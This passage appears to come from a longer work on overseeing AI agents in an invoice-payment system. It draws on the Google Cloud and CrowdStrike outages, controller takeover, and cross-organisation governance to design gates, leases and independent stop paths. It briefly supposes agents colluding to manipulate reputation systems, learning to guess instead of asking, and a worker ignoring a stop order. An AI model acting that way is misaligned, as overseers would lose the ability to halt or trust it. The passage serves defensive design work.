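Google Cloud had such a shared failure on 12 June 2025. Its Service Control program checks that each request is authorised and within the caller's quota, or usage limit. Each region had its own copy and database. In May, Google added a new quota check region by region, but nothing during the rollout triggered the faulty code. On 12 June, an automated update added a policy with blank fields, and the databases copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

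The table combines the length of each step, from Google's report (reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation*, 2025), with clock times from Google's status updates (collected in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues*, 2025). The steps are counted from the official start at 10:49.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 10:45 | The faulty policy enters the databases |
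| 10:49 | Official start of the outage |
| By 10:59 | Engineers know the cause |
| About 11:14 | The switch that turns off the faulty check is ready |
| By 11:29 | The switch has reached every region |
| 11:46 | Google posts its first public notice |
| 12:48 | Every region except one has recovered |
| 13:49 | Official end |
| 18:18 | The last affected product recovers |

The 40 minutes in Google's report are therefore the time it took to switch off the faulty check. Most regions needed about two hours to recover. The report gives a recovery time of up to 2 hours 40 minutes for the slowest region, which is 20 minutes less than the status updates imply.

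That region was slow because restarting copies of Service Control all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. Google's remedy is randomised exponential backoff, in which each program waits a random time before retrying and waits longer after each failure. The invoice system could have the same problem. After a ten-minute outage, 6,000 requests would be waiting. A controller that handles 200 a second would need about 32 seconds to clear them, but if workers sent each request again after five seconds, it would spend much of its time on duplicates.

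The first notice was late because the outage had also taken down Google's status page. Some customers lost their own monitoring too, because it ran on Google Cloud. The invoice company should therefore keep its alarms and telephone lists on systems that don't depend on the controller.

The outage did not affect data streams or rented computers that were already running. Leases can protect the invoice workers in a similar way, since a worker with 20 seconds left on its lease can continue through a 10-second outage if the gate is still working.

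Google also plans to split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open. This is reasonable for a quota, because at worst some customers use more than their share. The invoice system's token limit could also fail open, but its comparison of bank accounts should still fail closed.

### When the load approaches capacity

Suppose a check takes the controller 5 milliseconds on average, so that it can handle *μ* = 200 checks a second. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* a second and checking times also vary at random, a simple queue formula gives the average time from request to answer:

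*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*).

| Checks a second | Number of workers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 5 milliseconds |
| 180 | 360 | 50 milliseconds |
| 198 | 396 | 500 milliseconds |

Between the last two rows, the load rises by 10% and the delay becomes ten times as long. At 200 checks a second, the queue grows without limit.

The controller also handles assignments, heartbeats and lease renewals. If each of these also takes 5 milliseconds, 20 workers generate about 25 requests a second, and the controller reaches its limit at about 160 workers instead of 400.

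The next table compares four remedies at 198 checks a second.

| Remedy | Average time | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A computer twice as fast | 5 milliseconds | The same problem returns as the system grows |
| Caching: the gate answers 80% of checks from stored approvals | 6 milliseconds for the rest | A revoked approval works until the stored copy expires |
| Splitting: two controllers with half the suppliers each | 10 milliseconds | Neither can enforce a company-wide limit alone |
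| Hierarchy: four local controllers that refer 10% of checks to the centre | 7 milliseconds locally, 12 for referred checks | Local budgets can run out while others have money left |

Caching works for permission to read order files, which seldom changes, but not for payments from a shared budget, because every payment changes the amount left. Splitting the checks by supplier keeps each supplier's budget in one place and limits an outage to half the suppliers. But the halves may be unequal, and a controller that received 70% of the checks would take 16 milliseconds. A hierarchy helps only if the local controllers can settle most cases themselves.

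Few companies will reach this limit with ordinary code. SoundGate, the gate that Khan tested, handled about 12,000 requests a second. Capacity is a more serious problem when central decisions require judgement. A clerk who needs 30 seconds per case can handle 120 an hour. By the same formula, a case takes five minutes on average, including the wait, when 108 arrive an hour, and a full hour when 119 do. An orchestrator agent that made one three-second model call at a time could decide only 20 of the 180 new invoices that arrive each minute. This is another reason to settle most cases by written rules.

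### When one wrong rule reaches every agent

A controller that can change every agent's rules at once can also spread a mistake to all of them. The security company CrowdStrike had this problem in July 2024 with its Falcon sensor, a program that looks for attacks on customers' computers.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor's code in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind, but it did not stage releases of the data files that specify what the sensor looks for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, or about 109,000 for each minute the file was available.

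According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new file required the sensor to examine 21 values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The sensor read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. A checking program had approved the file because the program was also written for 21 values. Earlier tests missed the mismatch because they accepted anything in the 21st place.

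Withdrawing the file protected only computers that had not yet received it. Microsoft published instructions for repairing the others by hand, and about 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

A controller distributes its rules in much the same way as CrowdStrike updates its Falcon sensor, though the sensor doesn't control agents. CrowdStrike and Google had both released their code in stages, but not the data that the code relied on. Google had a similar fault on 27 February 2026, when a configuration change overloaded a safety filter that all its Gemini models share. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026) reports that errors lasted 1 hour 58 minutes, until engineers had reversed the change, and that the fault also affected products built on the models, including Google's own support agent. A company that kept a second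 Gemini model as its backup could have lost both models at once.

The invoice company should test a new rule as carefully as new code. As with a new circuit breaker, the company can first record what the rule would have decided without acting on it. It can then apply the rule to one payer for an hour before extending it to all six. If a typing error raised the limit per invoice from $2,000 to $20,000 and someone noticed after ten minutes, one payer could have paid out up to $6 million by then, compared with up to $36 million for all six.

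Staged rollouts don't reliably reveal rare faults. One payer handles about 1,800 invoices an hour, so if a fault affects one invoice in 10,000, the first stage has about a one-in-six chance of encountering it. Google's region-by-region rollout didn't reveal its fault for the same reason. Testers should also send requests to the real gate program with blank, missing and very large values in every field. CrowdStrike now tests every field with specific values, and its sensor checks the length of the list before reading it.

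Releasing changes in stages can also create new faults. Hochstein (2025) asks in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* whether staged policy data will one day cause an outage because regions hold different versions. In the invoice system, one payer might use a supplier's new bank account while the other five still use the old one.

The company should roll out changes that widen authority in stages, but it should apply restrictions everywhere at once. If it revoked a permission in stages, the permission would still work wherever the change had not arrived.

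### When an attacker controls the controller

Suppose one administrator account can change the rules, issue permissions and delete logs. Whoever steals its password can raise the payment limit, change suppliers' bank details and order the workers to pay. The thief can also use the power to revoke permissions, which is meant for emergencies, to lock out the clerks trying to stop the theft.

The company can reduce this risk by dividing the powers. One person writes a rule, another approves it, and the gate accepts it only with both digital signatures. A separate service issues permissions under the approved rules but cannot change those rules. The logs go to a computer where none of these accounts can delete anything. Someone who steals one person's password can then propose a higher limit but not put it into effect.

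Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, presents AAM/5C, a reference model for the computer systems of large organisations. In this model, one layer proposes an action, a separate governance layer decides on it, and a security layer issues the authorisation. An enforcement point then verifies the authorisation before the target system acts.

Goujon argues that every action the enforcement point admits must carry a verified authorisation. This holds only if every path passes through a correct enforcement point, the keys are safe, and the system carries out exactly the action it verified. A bank credential left among the order files would break the first condition. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the action is good, so an attacker who took over the governance layer could obtain valid authorisations for harmful payments.

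The company therefore needs a way to stop the system that doesn't depend on the controller. This stop path should use a different computer, network connection and set of passwords. It should be able to close the gate but not open it, so that someone who steals its passwords can't open the gate either. The gate must close when ordered to, even if the controller reports that everything is normal. A rule that closes the gate when the controller's heartbeats stop is useful in an outage, but an attacker who had taken over the controller would keep the heartbeats going.

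As another safeguard, the company can agree with its bank on a daily limit that the controller cannot raise and a telephone procedure for blocking the account. Neither depends on the company's own computers.

An independent stop path must also be fast. Google had built its off switch for the faulty check in advance and identified the cause within ten minutes, but still needed 40 minutes to apply the switch everywhere. In that time, the invoice system would cause 24,000 outward effects. Drills should therefore time the independent path separately from the normal one.

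### What the controller cannot know

Even a reliable and secure controller receives mostly summaries. Two older arguments, one from cybernetics and one from economics, suggest that this limits what any central authority can do.

W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), concerns a regulator that tries to keep a system in a desired state. If *D* different disturbances can occur and the regulator has *R* different responses, the number of different outcomes *O* satisfies

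*O* ≥ *D*/*R*.

The law assumes that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

Suppose matchers encounter 12 kinds of difference, such as missing goods, damaged goods and price rises, and the controller has three responses. At least four outcomes remain possible, so the controller can't bring every case to the one right result. It does even worse if matchers report only "difference", because it then has to treat all 12 kinds alike.

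Ashby's law applies well to correcting agents' work but not to stopping it. The law assumes that the same response to different disturbances produces different outcomes. That assumption fails here because closing the gate stops further payments whether the cause is a fraudster, a faulty update or a broken scanner, so a single response is enough.

A company can also reduce the number of disturbances by using output schemas and narrow permissions, which exclude many possible errors before the controller has to respond. The workers' models handle much of the remaining variety, for instance by writing a different letter for each dispute.

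Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argues against central planning of an economy. The knowledge a planner needs is scattered among people who know their own circumstances, such as a shipper who knows which vessels will sail half-empty. Much of it changes too quickly, or is too particular, to reach the planner as statistics. Prices let people coordinate without having all of this knowledge. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce.

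Only part of this argument applies to software agents. Most of an agent's information about a case is text, which a controller can copy with almost no effort, whereas a planner cannot copy a shipper's experience. Using the text is harder. If every invoice leaves a record of 5,000 tokens, the invoice system produces 1.3 billion tokens a day, and a central model would have to process all of them to have the same information as the worker agents. Some knowledge also never reaches the agents. For example, a clerk may know that a supplier's bookkeeper is on holiday, which makes an urgent e-mail in the bookkeeper's name suspicious.

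Prices are harder to adapt to AI agents. The company could give each group of agents a daily allowance of clerk time and charge for every case they refer, so that they save the clerks' time for doubtful cases. But agents have no money of their own, so the charge affects their behavior only if rules or training make them respond to it. If training penalized referrals too heavily, agents might learn to guess instead of asking.

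A better remedy is to let agents decide locally within limits that the controller sets. Matchers, for example, pair goods listed under different names, while code checks the amount. When a case goes to a clerk, the controller should send the clerk the original order and delivery record as well as the matcher's summary.

### Where the company's reach ends

Better engineering cannot give a controller power over agents that belong to someone else. Reid and colleagues describe a company whose purchasing agent negotiates for servers on a shared marketplace. The company authorises $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its own system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company can still revoke the agent's permissions, but must settle the purchase through the marketplace's dispute process.

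A second check just before the agreement would have prevented this, and the company could have added one on its own. After the agreement, the company's options depend on which rules it shares with the seller.

| Power the company has over its own agents | Under rules shared with other organisations | In an open environment |
|---|---|---|
| Stop an agent | The platform may suspend another organisation's agent | The company can only refuse to deal with it |
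| Cancel an action | Possible during an agreed clearance period, then through a dispute process | Depends on the other party's goodwill or the courts |
| Find out who is responsible | A shared identity system and signed logs | Possible only if the other party has adopted an identity standard |
| Test the whole system | Joint tests in a shared environment | Tests against simulated agents |

Reid and colleagues divide the replacements for central control into agreements between organisations and the technical systems they share. An agreement can define words such as "authorised", set standards of conduct and name an arbitrator. Shared systems can require both agents to confirm the terms in a fixed format before making a deal, and can then delay the deal's completion.

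Suppose the company takes eight hours on average to notice a mistaken purchase, and that these times follow an exponential distribution. A four-hour clearance period would then let it cancel about 39% of mistaken purchases, and a 24-hour period about 95%. But with the 24-hour period, the seller would have to reserve the goods for a day without knowing whether the sale will go through.

Some harms are visible only to whoever runs the shared environment. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations whose pricing algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. In markets with two or three competitors, profit margins rose by about 36% after the stations adopted the algorithms. Each seller's controller would report higher profits and no fault. A marketplace could detect prices that rise together and suspend the agents with a circuit breaker whose thresholds it keeps secret.

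A marketplace with such powers is itself a central controller. It can go offline, distribute wrong rules or be taken over by attackers, and its members have less influence over it than over their own systems.

In open environments, no authority can shut down all agents or require them to carry an identity. A company can restrict its own agent to a few tasks and tools, which makes the agent safer but less useful. It can also adopt voluntary standards, which Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance because several independent authorities share the task. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, is an early example. It lets the merchant and the banks involved recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. This gives them a basis for refusing the agent's payment, though it doesn't let them stop the agent.

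Much of this shared infrastructure is immature. Reid and colleagues warn that agents could collude to manipulate a reputation system based on their reports about each other. Agents also increasingly write the tools that other agents use. The UK's AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship in 6% of tool servers in early 2025 and 62% a year later. If an agent finds a harmful tool in an open directory, it may be nobody's duty to remove it.

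If a supplier's agent sends the invoice system persuasive false claims, the company cannot turn that agent off. It can hold the supplier's payments, block the agent's messages and call someone at the supplier.

### The case for decentralised and mixed designs

In a decentralised design, agents or small groups of them coordinate with each other without a central controller approving their work. One group can continue when another fails, and decisions stay close to the people and records with the most information about a case. It may also be the only acceptable design when several organisations take part, because few companies would let a competitor control their agents.

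A system whose workers can act without going through a gate can still be stopped, but with less certainty. Suppose it has 20 workers, and each one that receives a stop order passes it to one more worker every second. Starting from one, the number that had received the order would double each second, and all 20 would have stopped after five seconds. They would cause about 35 more outward effects before stopping, compared with 10 when a gate closes. The extra 25 effects are a minor drawback. The greater danger is that one worker ignores the order, because it would cause 1,800 effects an hour with no gate to block them.

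Accountability also suffers. If ten agents approve a payment by vote, it can't be traced to a single decision, and each organisation involved may hold only part of the record. Reid and colleagues want a responsible person or organisation for every agent, because an AI system cannot answer for its actions. Signed logs can show who approved what, but the participants must still agree beforehand who pays for a mistake.

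Mixed designs keep some central powers but leave everyday decisions to the agents. They can be thought of as two loops. In a fast local loop, agents observe a case, decide and act within fixed limits. In a slower central loop, the company reviews the results, changes the limits and renews or withdraws authority.

The AAM/5C model is a detailed proposal of this kind. Its agents work in a cycle of five capabilities, called Capture, Comprehend, Choose, Coordinate and Control. Goujon adds a validation step to the cycle and connects it to the separate authorisation path described above. An AI model can thus reason about a case where it arises, but its proposal takes effect only if it passes a deterministic check against written policy. Components can also reach agreements with each other without referring every question to a centre.

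The proposal is a conceptual preprint without peer review or experimental results, but Goujon makes the model testable by setting out ten hypotheses and the results that would refute them. One target is for agents to reach agreement within half a second in 95% of cases. Even at that speed, agreement would take up to 100 times as long as a controller's 5-millisecond check, so the invoice system should use the model for disputes and not for every payment.

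The invoice company could build a simpler mixed design with four local gates, each responsible for five workers and a quarter of the daily budget. Each gate would hold a 30-second lease from the controller. Normally, a stop order would reach all four gates within about a second. If one gate lost its connection, its workers could cause up to 75 more effects before the lease ran out. If the central controller failed but recovered before the leases ran out, the outage would not interrupt the work.

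That is a modest loss of control, but only under conditions that may not hold as the design grows. Each local gate needs its own protection against bypasses, and someone has to keep the rules at all four consistent. If local managers may change those rules, the company must also record who made each change and who may overrule it. With only 20 workers and 10 checks a second, the invoice system doesn't need the extra capacity, so this design makes sense only if shorter interruptions are worth the added work.
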